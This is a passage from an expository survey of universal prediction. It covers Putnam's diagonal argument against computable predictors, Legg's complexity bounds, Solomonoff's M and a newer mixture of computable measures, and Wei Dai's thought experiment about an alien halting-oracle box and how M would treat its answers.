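The result is 101010…, one of the simplest patterns. Laplace's rule cannot learn it because the rule counts the 1s and ignores their order. It gives the first six bits a probability of 1/140, a loss of about 7.1 bits, whereas giving each bit a probability of 1/2 would lose only 6.

Mixing the rule in equal parts with a predictor that is certain of 101010… repairs its failure on that sequence, but the mixture has a diagonal sequence of its own. After the same six bits, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 281/282. At the start, it gives a 1 a probability of 3/4, so its diagonal sequence starts with 0. This refutes the predictor certain of alternation and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues as 01101010…. Adding a predictor for that sequence would produce yet another diagonal sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues point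 out that the rival that bets against p takes only about as long to run as p. Adding many such rivals to a mixture makes it much slower, and the enlarged mixture still has a rival of the same kind.

### How complex a strong predictor must be

No program can learn every computable sequence, but a program might still learn all the simple ones. Shane Legg studied this possibility in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors output a single bit at each step instead of probabilities, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

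For every n, some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. It needs one number, h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits of data, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one of these h programs whose first k output bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. When k is small, the h programs may include some that later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only programs that print forever print k + 1 bits, and the data eventually rule out all the wrong ones. The same counting trick compresses the halting table. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), the whole predictor takes about n bits, plus a term of the order of log2 n.

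Legg proves that no predictor with far fewer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Every k-bit predictor has a diagonal sequence, on which it gets every bit wrong. This sequence can be described in k + c bits, where c is the length of the instructions for constructing it from the predictor, so its complexity is at most k + c. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its diagonal sequence must have a complexity greater than n, so k + c is greater than n. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must contain about a million bits.

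Once n is large enough, no fixed set of axioms can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, for the same reason that none can prove high lower bounds on K. If such a proof existed, a short program given only n could search the proofs and print the predictor, but any such predictor must have complexity of at least about n. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and universal machine. He concludes that no elegant and highly general computable theory of prediction exists, and that beyond some point progress must come mainly from experiment.

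Legg's theorems do not quite support so broad a conclusion. His own predictor is easy to describe apart from the number h, and h is hard to find only because some programs print extremely slowly. He also proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program prints within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. The same holds for any faster-growing computable limit. So the sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are ones that nobody could generate in practice. The short predictor is computable, so there is a diagonal sequence that it never learns, but every program for that sequence exceeds the time limit for infinitely many n.

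### How semimeasures avoid the argument, and where it returns

Solomonoff's mixture of all computable measures meets Putnam's demand for universality but not his demand for computability, as Solomonoff noted when he proposed it in 1964. Levin's framework requires the predictor only to be lower semicomputable, but it must dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, not just the computable measures among them. M meets both conditions.

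Enlarging the class blocks the diagonal argument, as an example with functions on whole numbers shows. Suppose f1, f2, f3 and so on is a computable list of functions that give an answer for every input, and define g(i) as fi(i) + 1. Then g is computable but differs from every function on the list, so no such list is complete. Now suppose the list contains all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. Then g is on the list, say as f7, and g(7) would have to equal g(7) + 1. This is not a contradiction, because the program for g runs forever on input 7.

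Putnam's construction fails against M for a similar reason. To write the next bit, a program would have to know whether M gives 1 a probability above one half, and rising lower bounds on M(x) and M(x1) may never settle this. Leike and Hutter explicitly define a sequence that always does the opposite of what M predicts, and M loses at least one bit per symbol on it. But M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so no program can print this one, and it doesn't contradict M's guarantees.

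The same difficulty applies to M's forecasts, the ratios M(x1)/M(x). These ratios are limit computable because M(x) is never zero and a machine with a halting oracle can calculate both M(x1) and M(x) to any accuracy.

The forecasts are not lower semicomputable, however, and Sterkenburg proves this with a second diagonal construction. Suppose a program could print rising lower bounds on the probability that M gives to a 1 after any given string. We apply it to longer and longer runs of 1s. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so M learns it, and after enough 1s its probability for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The lower bounds will eventually show this for some run. We write a 0 after that run and go back to writing 1s. A run of 1s followed by a single 0 and then 1s forever is also computable, so M's probability for a 1 will exceed 1/2 again, and the lower bounds will eventually show where. We then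 write another 0 there and continue in the same way.

The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each at a point where M assigned 1 a probability above 1/2. Each of these 0s adds more than one bit to M's loss, so the total loss is infinite. But M's loss on a computable sequence is finite, so the supposed program cannot exist. The proof needs only a way to confirm that a probability is above 1/2, which rising lower bounds provide, while Putnam's construction also needs a way to recognise when it is not.

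Leike and Hutter's earlier proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row, but M's probability that the second copy will match the first does not converge to 1. If M's forecasts were lower semicomputable, one could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that copies M's forecasts for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit matching it. On such a sequence, this semimeasure would outperform M by an unbounded number of bits, which M's dominance rules out.

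So M is universal for a class of semimeasures that contains M itself, but the forecasts someone would use from it lie outside the corresponding class of predictors. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument still applies to M.

### The same conflict with a halting oracle

One response is to treat every limit computable predictor, including M, as a possible method. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate the forecasts of all of them, but it can also run Putnam's construction on any of them. If p is limit computable, so is the sequence that always does the opposite of what p predicts, and so is the rival that predicts this sequence perfectly. Therefore, no limit computable predictor can match all the others.

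Levin's idea also works at this level. Take all the semimeasures that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from below. One of them dominates the rest. Sterkenburg's construction applies to its forecasts, though, with the oracle available at every step, and shows that no program with a halting oracle can approximate them from below. Calculating them takes an oracle for the halting problem of oracle machines. At that level Putnam's construction works again, and Sterkenburg points out that the two proofs together rule out success at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. (Reflective oracles avoid the conflict by answering some questions at random.)

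### Completeness and approximation

Solomonoff accepted the mathematics but did not regard it as an objection to his method. He called a prediction method complete if, given enough data, it is sure to find any regularity that a program can describe. Putnam's construction proves that no complete method is computable. Solomonoff preferred completeness to computability, and wrote that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

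Putnam's construction also shows how much worse than M a computable approximation can predict. Suppose p is such an approximation with a 10,000-bit program, and the data are the first million bits of p's diagonal sequence. Then p's total log loss is at least 999,998 bits. M's is at most about 10,000 bits however long the sequence runs, because a program slightly longer than p's prints the entire sequence. The sequence is not especially hard to generate, since each bit takes about as much computation as one of p's forecasts. A better approximation could learn this sequence, but it would then fail on its own diagonal sequence.

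Another objection is that M depends on the choice of universal machine, and versions defined by different machines can make different predictions after any finite amount of data. Defenders usually reply that these differences fade as data accumulate. Any two versions dominate each other, so each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging. When critics object that M is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can approximate it.

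These two replies do not work together. A usable approximation has to be a computable predictor, and every computable predictor gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, which is infinite and computable. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two do not dominate each other, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. For example, as the data 101010… continue, the repaired version of Laplace's rule above becomes almost certain of each next bit, while Laplace's rule itself stays close to 1/2. Their disagreement about the whole future approaches its maximum, because the repaired version is nearly certain that the alternation will go on forever and Laplace's rule gives this a probability of zero. In such a case, more data cannot correct a bad choice of machine or approximation method.

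One could admit only approximations that dominate one another, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start. That is a substantial assumption about the data, of the kind Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. One could also answer that the forecaster's real probabilities are M's and that the approximations only estimate them. But it is doubtful that a person or a computer could have uncomputable probabilities if everything they can represent or act on is computable.

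Sterkenburg notes that for any two ideal versions of M, there are individual sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The log-loss bound, however, applies to every sequence.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend M on different grounds. They do not propose it as a method. They treat it as the optimum for a predictor with unlimited computing time, against which one can judge real methods. To support this they prove a sharper version of the log-loss bound. Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. M's extra loss against the rival is at most a constant plus

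log2 ( M with access to p, applied to x / M applied to x )

This is the number of bits that M would save on x if it were given the rival's code. It can be interpreted as the information that p contains about x. Suppose the rival's code includes a million random bits that have nothing to do with the data. The older bound, which depends on the length of the rival's description, would allow M an extra loss of a million bits. The new bound stays small because those random bits would not help M predict x.

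They also prove that no short program can create new information about x, even by using random numbers. A rival can therefore beat M by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that M lacked. For example, a predictor that stores a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of M's forecast would beat M by at least one bit per symbol, but no program could compute that sequence.

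This is a good reason to use M as a standard of comparison, but it does not answer Sterkenburg's claim that no universal prediction method exists. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some other computable predictor. The reason also does not single out M. They mention that several other limit computable predictors also dominate all the computable ones and seem to have similar properties, and say they chose M for simplicity.

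### Mixing only the computable measures

Sterkenburg argues that M could equally be called the best available compromise between Putnam's two demands or unsatisfactory on both counts. It is a compromise in that it is almost computable and its guarantees cover only slightly more than the computable predictors. But M still fails if computability is required, and if it isn't, there is no obvious reason to use semimeasures. The mixture of all the computable measures also learns every computable pattern, and it rests on the more natural assumption that the data come from a computable source.

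It also has no lost probability to explain. Some authors interpret M's lost probability as the chance that the data end. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can represent any prediction problem, they should also be able to represent the end of the data.

Until recently, M's defenders could answer that the mixture of computable measures seemed even harder to compute than M. To use only genuine measures, one apparently has to know which programs define them. A program defines a measure only if it gives an answer for every string, and even a halting oracle cannot decide whether it does. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that their version of the mixture, D, is not even limit computable. Similarly, Leike and Hutter proved that if one removes from M the contributions of all programs that eventually stop printing, the remainder is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines.

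In August 2026, Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, showed that the problem disappears if one chooses the weights differently. Cole Wyeth, who worked out the algorithm with Ebtekar and Hutter, does not try to remove the programs that fail to define a measure. He replaces each of them with some computable measure. For each program on the list, the procedure is as follows:

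1. Ask the program for estimates of its probabilities, one at a time in a fixed order, with the required accuracy rising as more strings come in. Each estimate limits the probability of one string to a small interval.
2. After each answer, check that the intervals so far are consistent with some probability measure. If they are not, stop asking.
3. At any moment, use a standard measure that fits all the intervals found so far. Wyeth suggests the one that gives as much probability as possible to the earliest strings in alphabetical order.

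If the program defines a measure, the intervals shrink around its values and the standard measures converge to it. If it doesn't, it eventually gives an inconsistent answer or fails to answer a question, and the procedure adds no more intervals. The final standard measure then depends on finitely many intervals, so it is computable. The order of the questions matters because if the procedure skipped an unanswered question and went on to the next, a faulty program might supply infinitely many intervals, and Wyeth believes the resulting measure might not be computable.

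Every program on the list ends up with a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has not yet answered ever will, but the procedure's guesses converge in either case. If the weights are computable and sum to 1, the mixture is a limit computable probability measure that dominates every computable predictor.

Hutter and Muchnik's conjecture about D can still be true, because D gives no weight to the faulty programs. In the list of programs, each weight is larger than all the later weights combined, so anyone who knew the total weight of the genuine measures could work out, program by program, which programs are genuine measures. A halting oracle cannot decide which programs are genuine measures, so it cannot calculate the total either. Wyeth's mixture avoids this problem because its total weight is always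 1.

Wyeth's result makes Sterkenburg's question harder to dismiss. M is lower semicomputable and Wyeth's mixture is not, but prediction depends on their forecasts, which are limit computable in both cases. Wyeth argues that the mixture would be a reasonable basis for Solomonoff induction and for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, and that its existence weakens the case that M is the one natural universal prior.

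A mixture of measures may also behave better on individual sequences. Solomonoff's convergence theorem says that M's forecasts converge to those of a computable source μ with probability 1, so they can still fail to converge on a set of sequences with probability 0. By the standard definition, a sequence is random for μ if M's probability for its beginnings never exceeds μ's by more than a constant factor. Hutter and Muchnik found that, for at least one version of M, there is a sequence that is random for a fair coin but on which M's forecasts do not converge to 1/2. D's forecasts converge to μ's on every sequence that is random for μ. Wyeth expects that his algorithm can be adapted to the weights that Hutter and Muchnik used, but has not checked the details.

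M still has one advantage over the mixture of computable measures. Its class includes semimeasures that no computable measure can imitate, such as the counting machine that predicts the halting sequence, and the mixture does not dominate them all. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence that shows the difference. If one knows which of the first k programs on their list define measures, one can compute the mixture of those measures and a diagonal sequence for it. After 2k bits of this sequence, the mixture's loss is about 2k bits. M's loss is only about k bits, because a description of the sequence mainly has to record whether each of the k programs defines a measure, at one bit each. The measures further down the list have too little weight to make up the difference.

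Hutter and Muchnik run the construction with a larger k on each new stretch of the sequence, which puts M ahead of D by about √n − log2 n bits after n bits, or roughly 980 bits after a million. The resulting sequence is uncomputable and not random for any computable measure. On data that are random for some computable source, M's lead over D never exceeds a constant. The choice between M and D therefore matters for long-run log loss only if no computable source would plausibly produce the data.

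## The alien black box that solves the halting problem

In *is induction unformalizable?*, a July 2005 mailing-list post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, tells a story in which Solomonoff induction seems to reason badly (Dai, 2005). Aliens contact Earth and report that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They sell sealed black boxes, which they say are halting oracles that answer one question per hour, and they leave a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so people want to buy the boxes. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior. It announces that halting oracles have zero probability, that the sample must have been right by pure chance, and that nobody may buy a box.

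The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The box passes every test that anyone can carry out.
2. A reasonable person who saw this would come to think that the box may really be a halting oracle.
3. Solomonoff induction gives that hypothesis zero probability, whatever the evidence.
4. So Solomonoff induction does not capture what people mean by induction.

Dai added that a prior built on a stronger kind of computer would face the same problem one level up. Trusting the box could mean predicting its answers, using them to make decisions, or believing the general law that it is always right. M does better at some of these than at others, so whether the argument works against M depends on which one is meant.

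### What tests can show

Running a program can confirm the box's answer "halts" or refute its answer "never halts", but it can't refute "halts" or confirm "never halts". Even a correct "halts" may take longer than the age of the universe to confirm.

Mathematical proof settles some of the remaining cases. Testers can also ask questions whose answers they already know. Dai suggested choosing a solution at random and then building a hard problem around it, but the cryptographer Hal Finney doubted that such problems would be as hard as the general case. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), he also worried that success could have other explanations. If the box solves a problem that people have already solved, it may simply have more computing power than they do. If it solves an open problem whose answer people can check quickly, the aliens may have found a fast method for all problems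 of that kind, which would mean that P = NP. Finney found this much easier to imagine than a real halting oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money whether or not it was a halting oracle.

The difficulty applies to any bounded test. Suppose a test asks at most a million questions, each chosen by a program that can use earlier answers and a limited number of coin tosses. Only finitely many different questions could ever come up, so a box with a finite table of the correct answers would pass whenever a real oracle would. In Dai's thread, Moshe Looks, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, said his best guess was that the aliens' box had a limit of this kind, since the halting problem is unsolvable only for programs of unlimited length. Using the counting trick, such a device could store the answers for all programs of up to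 S bits in one number of about S bits, but it would need the full table to give them quickly.

Goertzel went further, arguing that a finite mind should give "uncomputable" and "uncomputable with the resources I have" the same probability because it can have no evidence that distinguishes them. If he is right, the second premise describes a mistake. But people accept many general laws on finite evidence, and a table that ends just beyond the longest program tested so far can seem the more contrived explanation. The second premise also requires only a probability above zero, which is enough for Dai's purposes.

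### How M predicts the box's answers

M assigns probabilities to strings of observations, and "this box is a halting oracle" is not such a string. A comment on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that every finite record of the box's behaviour has a positive probability under M, so the evidence never contradicts the prior. The zero probability in the third premise applies to the infinite record of the box's answers about every program, and it does not imply that M assigns a high probability to a mistake on the next question.

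M predicts the answers well even if the scientists choose their questions freely. Suppose they ask only about programs of up to 1,000 bits. One predictor in M's mixture treats the questions as coin tosses and computes the answers from a guess at how many of these programs halt. The guess takes 1,001 bits, and the number 1,000 takes another 22 in Levin's doubled code. M's total loss on the questions and answers together is therefore at most the length of the questions in bits, plus 1,023 bits and a constant. If the scientists ask a million questions, the extra loss is about 0.001 bits per answer. So the AI in the story has no reason to call the box's successes pure chance, because M gives most of its weight to predictors that get the answers right.

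Dai replied to Looks that the AI would assign a prior probability of only about 2^−S to the box being right about all programs of up to S bits, because knowing which of them halt is equivalent to knowing the first S bits of Omega. This seems damaging because a person would assign a much higher probability, which would approach some positive constant as S grows, while the AI's would go to zero. Even if tests had shown the box to be right for all programs of up to S bits, the AI would assign a probability of only 2^−100 to its being right up to S + 100 bits.

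The figure is correct, but it and the person's confidence concern different claims. One can use the box to read Omega digit by digit. Once the first n digits are known, one can append a 1 and ask the box about the program that approximates Omega from below and halts if the sum exceeds the resulting number. If the program halts, the next digit is 1; otherwise it is 0. M gives the correct list of the next 100 digits a probability of about 2^−100. A person who trusts the box completely doesn't know what it will print either, so they would also give each possible list 2^−100. The person is confident only that the list will be correct, whatever it turns out to be. This claim affects predictions only if there is some other way to observe whether the digits are correct.

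A comment on *Open Problems* proposes such a connection. The predictor uses the box to find out which programs halt. It then predicts that the programs labelled non-halting will still be running at every later check, and gives the others a small chance of halting at each step. It mixes these predictions with a fallback method in case the box is wrong. This strategy is computable because it uses the box's answers only as data, and M does about as well.

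This strategy is unnecessary for M, though, because a predictor can run a program for a given number of steps to see whether it has halted by then. Trusting the box saves computing time, which is useful to people but irrelevant to M. The box can improve M's predictions only where one uncomputable thing carries information about another.

When Dai raised the issue again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gave the general reply. He argued that Solomonoff's method competes with every computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about things the reasoner believes are uncomputable, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If a person's forecasts are computable, the log-loss bound applies to them. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M at prediction, even by believing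 in uncomputable physics.

He then asked what would happen if people used uncomputable physics to extend their own thinking. A person who consults the box in private could predict some sequences far better than M. If M's data also include the box's answers, however, the person's method is again a computable rule applied to a shared record, and the log-loss bound covers it.

### A sheet of Omega's digits

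In a variant of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Omega. People verify the first few digits quickly and a few more over the following generations. According to the objection, Omega is algorithmically random, so M will always give the next digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being correct, however many earlier digits have been verified. People, by contrast, would become increasingly confident that the whole sheet is right.

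Even without the sheet, M does not predict exactly 50% for each digit. Its total loss on the first n digits of Omega stays within a constant of n bits, but individual forecasts can still vary. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (Milovanov, 2020) describes an example that goes back to Hutter and Muchnik. Let Q(x) be the probability that random coin tosses, read as the binary digits of a number, begin with x and give a number below Omega. Q is lower semicomputable because a program can approximate Omega from below. Suppose x is a beginning of Omega and the next digit is 0. No number below Omega starts with x followed by 1, so Q predicts the 0 with certainty. When the next digit is 1, Q gives it a probability below 1/2, and Q's total loss after n digits is never below n bits. Q is not universal, but it becomes part of a universal predictor if we give it a weight close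 to 1 and share the rest among all the other predictors. On Omega, the forecasts of this version of M keep moving far away from 50%.

The more serious mistake is to leave the sheet out of the data. Suppose the sheet is correct, and the data consist of its thousand digits followed by the digits that mathematicians later establish for themselves. Consider a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each digit on the sheet and then predicts with certainty that the established digits will repeat them. Its total loss is 1,000 bits, however many digits the mathematicians check. M's total loss is therefore at most 1,000 + c bits, where c is roughly the length of this predictor's description. Because Omega's digits are incompressible, M loses at least 1,000 − d bits on the sheet, for some constant d. It therefore loses at most c + d bits on all the established digits together.

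If M gave each established digit a probability of 50%, it would lose another 1,000 bits by the end of the sheet. But if c + d is 100, M can give the true digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, so for most of the sheet it must predict that the next digit will match. The 50% claim is therefore false once M has read the sheet.

This doesn't show that M's predictions would rely on the sheet as soon as people would. Establishing the first n digits of Omega means settling the halting problem for every program of up to n bits, so nobody could check more than a small part of the sheet, and we can't infer anything about the first twenty digits from a bound of 100 bits. How soon M's predictions rely on the sheet depends on the choice of universal machine and on the rest of M's data, such as whether the aliens' other statements have been true.

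### Learning a rule about some of the bits

Now suppose the aliens leave two boxes. The scientists use both to read out Omega, recording each digit from the first box and then the same digit from the second, so every second bit in the record repeats the bit before it. To trust the second box to agree with the first, a predictor must learn this rule about half of the bits while the other half remain unpredictable. If the unpredictable bits were real coin tosses, the whole record would come from a computable source, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem would apply. Sterkenburg's 2026 overview accordingly defines a universally reliable predictor by its success on computable sequences and measures, so the definition does not cover a record of Omega's digits.

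The log-loss bound does apply, but it limits M's total loss on both boxes' digits, not its loss on the copies alone. A predictor that gives each of the first box's digits probability 1/2 and copies them for the second loses n bits on n pairs, so M loses at most n + c. M could therefore lose n − 50 bits on the first box's digits and 50 bits on the copies and still satisfy the bound. This could not happen with the sheet, because all the unpredictable digits came first and M's loss on them could be only a limited amount below one bit per digit.

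Comparing M with a hybrid predictor that uses M's forecasts for the first box and the copying rule for the second does not repair the argument, because M may not dominate the hybrid. If it did, M's loss on the copies could never exceed a constant, since the hybrid has the same loss as M on the first box's digits and none on the copies. But M is guaranteed to dominate only lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the hybrid may not be one because M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable.

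Marcus Hutter raised the question of whether M learns such partial rules in 2004, and it resisted experts for six years. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that M can fail, even on the rule that every second bit repeats the one before, which any child would soon notice. They also showed that the normalised version of M succeeds. Normalised M rescales the two forecasts so that they add up to 1:

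probability of a 1 after x = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Their practical motive was classification. A system that learns to recognise handwritten characters sees a sequence of images, each followed by its label. A simple rule may connect each label with its image even if no computable source produces the images.

#### How plain M fails

The failure comes from M's lost probability. Lattimore and colleagues first build strings after which M assigns a high probability to the data stopping. They fix a number n and start with the empty string. They then approximate M from below, and whenever the lower bound for a one-bit extension of the current string exceeds 2^−n, they add the opposite bit. Each step discards more than 2^−n of M's total probability, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. When the steps end, both one-bit extensions of the final string z have probability at most 2^−n under M.

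But z is quite probable, because a program given only n can carry out these steps and print z as it goes. For n = 50, a self-delimiting code for n takes 14 bits, so M(z) is at least about 2^−14, while M(z0) and M(z1) add up to at most 2^−49. Under M, the chance that any further bit follows z is therefore at most 2^−35, up to a constant factor. Almost all of the probability of z comes from programs that print z and then run forever without printing anything more.

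Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind, with n growing faster and faster, and then write every bit twice. A program that prints the original string up to some point and then stops printing can be converted into one that prints the doubled string and stops just before the last copied bit. At infinitely many points in the sequence, M therefore assigns a fixed share of its probability to the data ending there. Its probability for the copied bit at those points stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, however long the copying rule has held.

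M's loss on the copies is then infinite. Its total loss is still within a constant of the rule-following predictor's, because M's lower loss on the other bits offsets its loss on the copies. This construction makes those other bits far easier to predict than coin tosses.

The failure is less serious than it sounds, because M's error is only that the probability it gives to the data ending does not go to zero. Its probability for the correct copy never falls below some positive constant, and its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. Anyone who chose between 0 and 1 by comparing M's two forecasts would therefore choose the correct copy every time from some point on.

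#### Why normalised M succeeds

Let f be a computable rule that uses the data so far to either predict the next bit or abstain. Suppose f makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and all of them are right. Then the probability that normalised M assigns to the bits f predicts converges to 1. This holds for any such sequence, even if the other bits follow no pattern.

The proof compares the right and wrong continuations at a point where f makes a prediction. Suppose a program prints the data so far and then the wrong bit. Because f is computable, anyone who runs the program can recognise the first violation of the rule and cut off the output there, so the program serves as a self-delimiting description of the string ending in the wrong bit. M's probability for the wrong continuation is therefore about 2^−K, where K is that string's complexity. Changing the last bit of a string changes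 its complexity by at most a constant, so 2^−K is about the same for the right continuation.

M gives the right continuation a much larger probability than this. A self-delimiting program must encode where its string ends, whereas a program that counts towards M may keep printing after the string. In 2010, Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that 2^−K becomes negligible compared with M along every infinite sequence. The probability of the wrong continuation therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the right one, so the rescaled forecast for the right bit goes to 1.

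Normalising M never lowers the probability of a bit that occurs, so all the log-loss bounds still hold. Normalised M is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Predicting with it is no harder than predicting with M, because M's forecasts are also only limit computable.

This makes the reply to Dai exact. If the two boxes always agree, the probability normalised M assigns to the second box matching the first converges to 1, whatever the first prints. A single box is enough if the questions are related. After asking about programs p and q, the scientists can ask about a program that runs p and then q, which halts exactly when both do. Normalised M will learn to predict the third answer from the first two.

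The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't determine how many successes are needed. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the complexity of f might bound the total shortfall, but did not prove it. They also asked whether the result extends to rules that give probabilities instead of definite predictions. Kusum (2026) reports in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this question is still open for the ordinary predictor.

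The rule may also give no answer on some strings, as long as it makes a prediction or explicitly abstains at every point of the actual data. For example, normalised M can learn to predict the first bit that each program in a list prints, if every program on the list prints something. This extension does not cover predicting the 1s in the halting sequence. A procedure that runs each program and predicts "halts" when the program stops will find all the 1s, but at a 0 it runs forever without abstaining. No computable rule can predict the 1s and abstain at the 0s, because it would solve the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for procedures that run forever at the 0s.

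### Using the answers

Good forecasts do not automatically lead to good decisions. In the 2009 exchange, Dai proposed a game in which each player must guess the next bit of a sequence and cannot express uncertainty. A being with a halting oracle writes the sequence, making each bit the opposite of M's guess. M never scores, but a player who always guesses 0 scores infinitely often, because M cannot keep guessing 0 forever. If it did, every bit from some point on would be 1, and M would eventually guess 1.

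Yudkowsky objected that the guarantees concern probabilities. M never gives the true bit more than 1/2 on this sequence, but its total loss can exceed that of coin tossing by at most a constant. Its forecasts therefore converge to 1/2, and the game turns tiny differences from 1/2 into complete failure. Every deterministic guesser fails completely on some sequence. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested guessing at random, with more weight on strategies that have done well. Picking each guess at random with M's probabilities would already be right about half the time. No computable guesser can sustain a higher rate on this sequence, because M's loss would then be clearly below one bit per symbol.

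Yudkowsky also asked for an example without a hostile superintelligence, and Dai offered a bet on busy beaver numbers. The data consist of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100. The best computable strategy is always to bet on 1. A person who knows how the sequence is defined can see this, because after the first few runs no program will find where a run ends, and betting on 1 throughout a run earns far more than the single payment of 1 for predicting the 0 that ends it.

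An agent that maximises expected payoff under M bets on 0 whenever M gives a 0 more than a 2^−100 chance. This happens at lengths with a short description, such as twice the length of the previous run. The agent is wrong at these points and gives up 2^−100 each time. These mistakes recur in run after run, so the agent falls behind the person by an unlimited amount.

Fewer than 2^100 lengths have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the agent loses at most about 1 per run, while the person's earnings from a run soon exceed any number one could write out. To answer the objection that the mistakes become too rare, Dai also described a version with slowly growing runs whose lengths still have no short description in terms of the earlier ones.

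The person in this example reasons in a way that computable forecasts do not capture, because one can prove that one bet has a higher expected value than another without being able to calculate either value. Dai describes someone who believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100) and can win BB(101) by betting on it. That person knows the bet is good but can't write either number in decimal form. So M's guarantee against computable forecasters does not extend to every decision that a computable reasoner could justify.

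The story also gives the AI the ability to calculate M's forecasts exactly, which would make the box useless to it. Let c be the length of a code that makes M's universal machine run the rest of its input as a self-delimiting program and print 0 if that program halts. Every n-bit program that halts adds 2^−(n+c) to M(0), the probability M assigns to the first bit being 0 before it has seen any data. Knowing M(0) exactly would therefore settle every halting question in the same way as knowing Omega, so an AI that could calculate it would already be a halting oracle.

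A real AI could only approximate M, and the box would be very valuable to it. *Open Problems* asks whether an AI programmed to approximate Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent people could build, even if it lacked what people would consider correct beliefs. The theorems about M do not settle this. Whether an approximation learns to use the box depends on whether it has time to examine a strategy that relies on the box.

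### Believing the law

The probability M assigns to a general law can approach 1 if a program can generate the data that the law describes. After a long run of 1s, for example, M assigns a probability close to 1 to all later bits being 1s. M can also assign positive probability to some laws about uncomputable data. The predictor that treats the first box's bits as coin tosses and predicts that the second box will repeat them has positive weight in M, so M assigns positive probability to the two boxes agreeing forever.

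If the scientists go through all programs in order, only the halting sequence satisfies the law that the box is right about every program. M therefore gives this law probability zero at the start and after any number of correct answers, even when the probability it gives to the next answer being correct is close to one. Dai's third premise is correct on this point. Finney accepted the consequence and concluded that anyone who really believes in the universal prior should say that the aliens are tricking Earth. He thought that evidence for or against the prior should come more from mathematics and logic than from experience.

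M's probabilities differ most clearly from a believer's on bets without a deadline. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the box ever makes a mistake or stops answering. At M's probabilities the ticket is worth the full dollar, however long the box has been right. Someone who gives the law a probability of 90% would sell it for anything above ten cents. If the box is a real oracle and answers forever, the buyer never collects, but there is also no date on which the bet is lost. If the ticket had a deadline, its payoff would depend on a finite record, and M gives every finite record a positive probability.

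## Wider priors that allow for a halting oracle

M gives zero probability to the law that the aliens' box is right about every program, and no run of correct answers changes this. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that people would build such a prior into an AI, which could then never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed. The obvious remedy is a prior that gives the law a positive probability. Several such priors exist, and they differ in what they still rule out and how hard they are to compute.

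### Giving the universal machine a halting oracle

The most direct way to widen the prior M is to redefine it on a more powerful machine. Let M′(x) be the probability that a universal machine with a halting oracle, reading random bits, prints a string beginning with x. M′ dominates every semimeasure that a program with the oracle can approximate from below, including M.

A short oracle program prints the halting sequence by querying the oracle about each program in turn. M′'s total loss on the sequence is therefore at most the length of the oracle program. As correct answers accumulate, the probability M′ assigns to all later answers being correct approaches 1.

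How much this improves the forecasts depends on the sequence. M already loses at most 32 bits plus a constant on the first million bits of the halting sequence, so M′ can reduce the loss only slightly. On the first million digits of Omega, M loses about a million bits, while M′ loses only a constant number because an oracle program can print Omega.

M′ still gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for oracle machines, which is why Dai rejected this repair in his original post. M′ is also harder to use than M, because calculating its forecasts requires an oracle that strong. Kusum notes that every oracle whose answers are fixed leads to the same regress.

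A smaller change allows for the halting oracle without this drawback. The new prior is a mixture that gives half its weight to M and half to a predictor that assigns probability 1 to the halting sequence. If the scientists choose their own questions, the second predictor can treat the questions as coin tosses and assign probability 1 to each correct answer. The mixture dominates M and gives the law a probability of at least 1/2 before any answers come in. Its forecasts, like M's, are limit computable.

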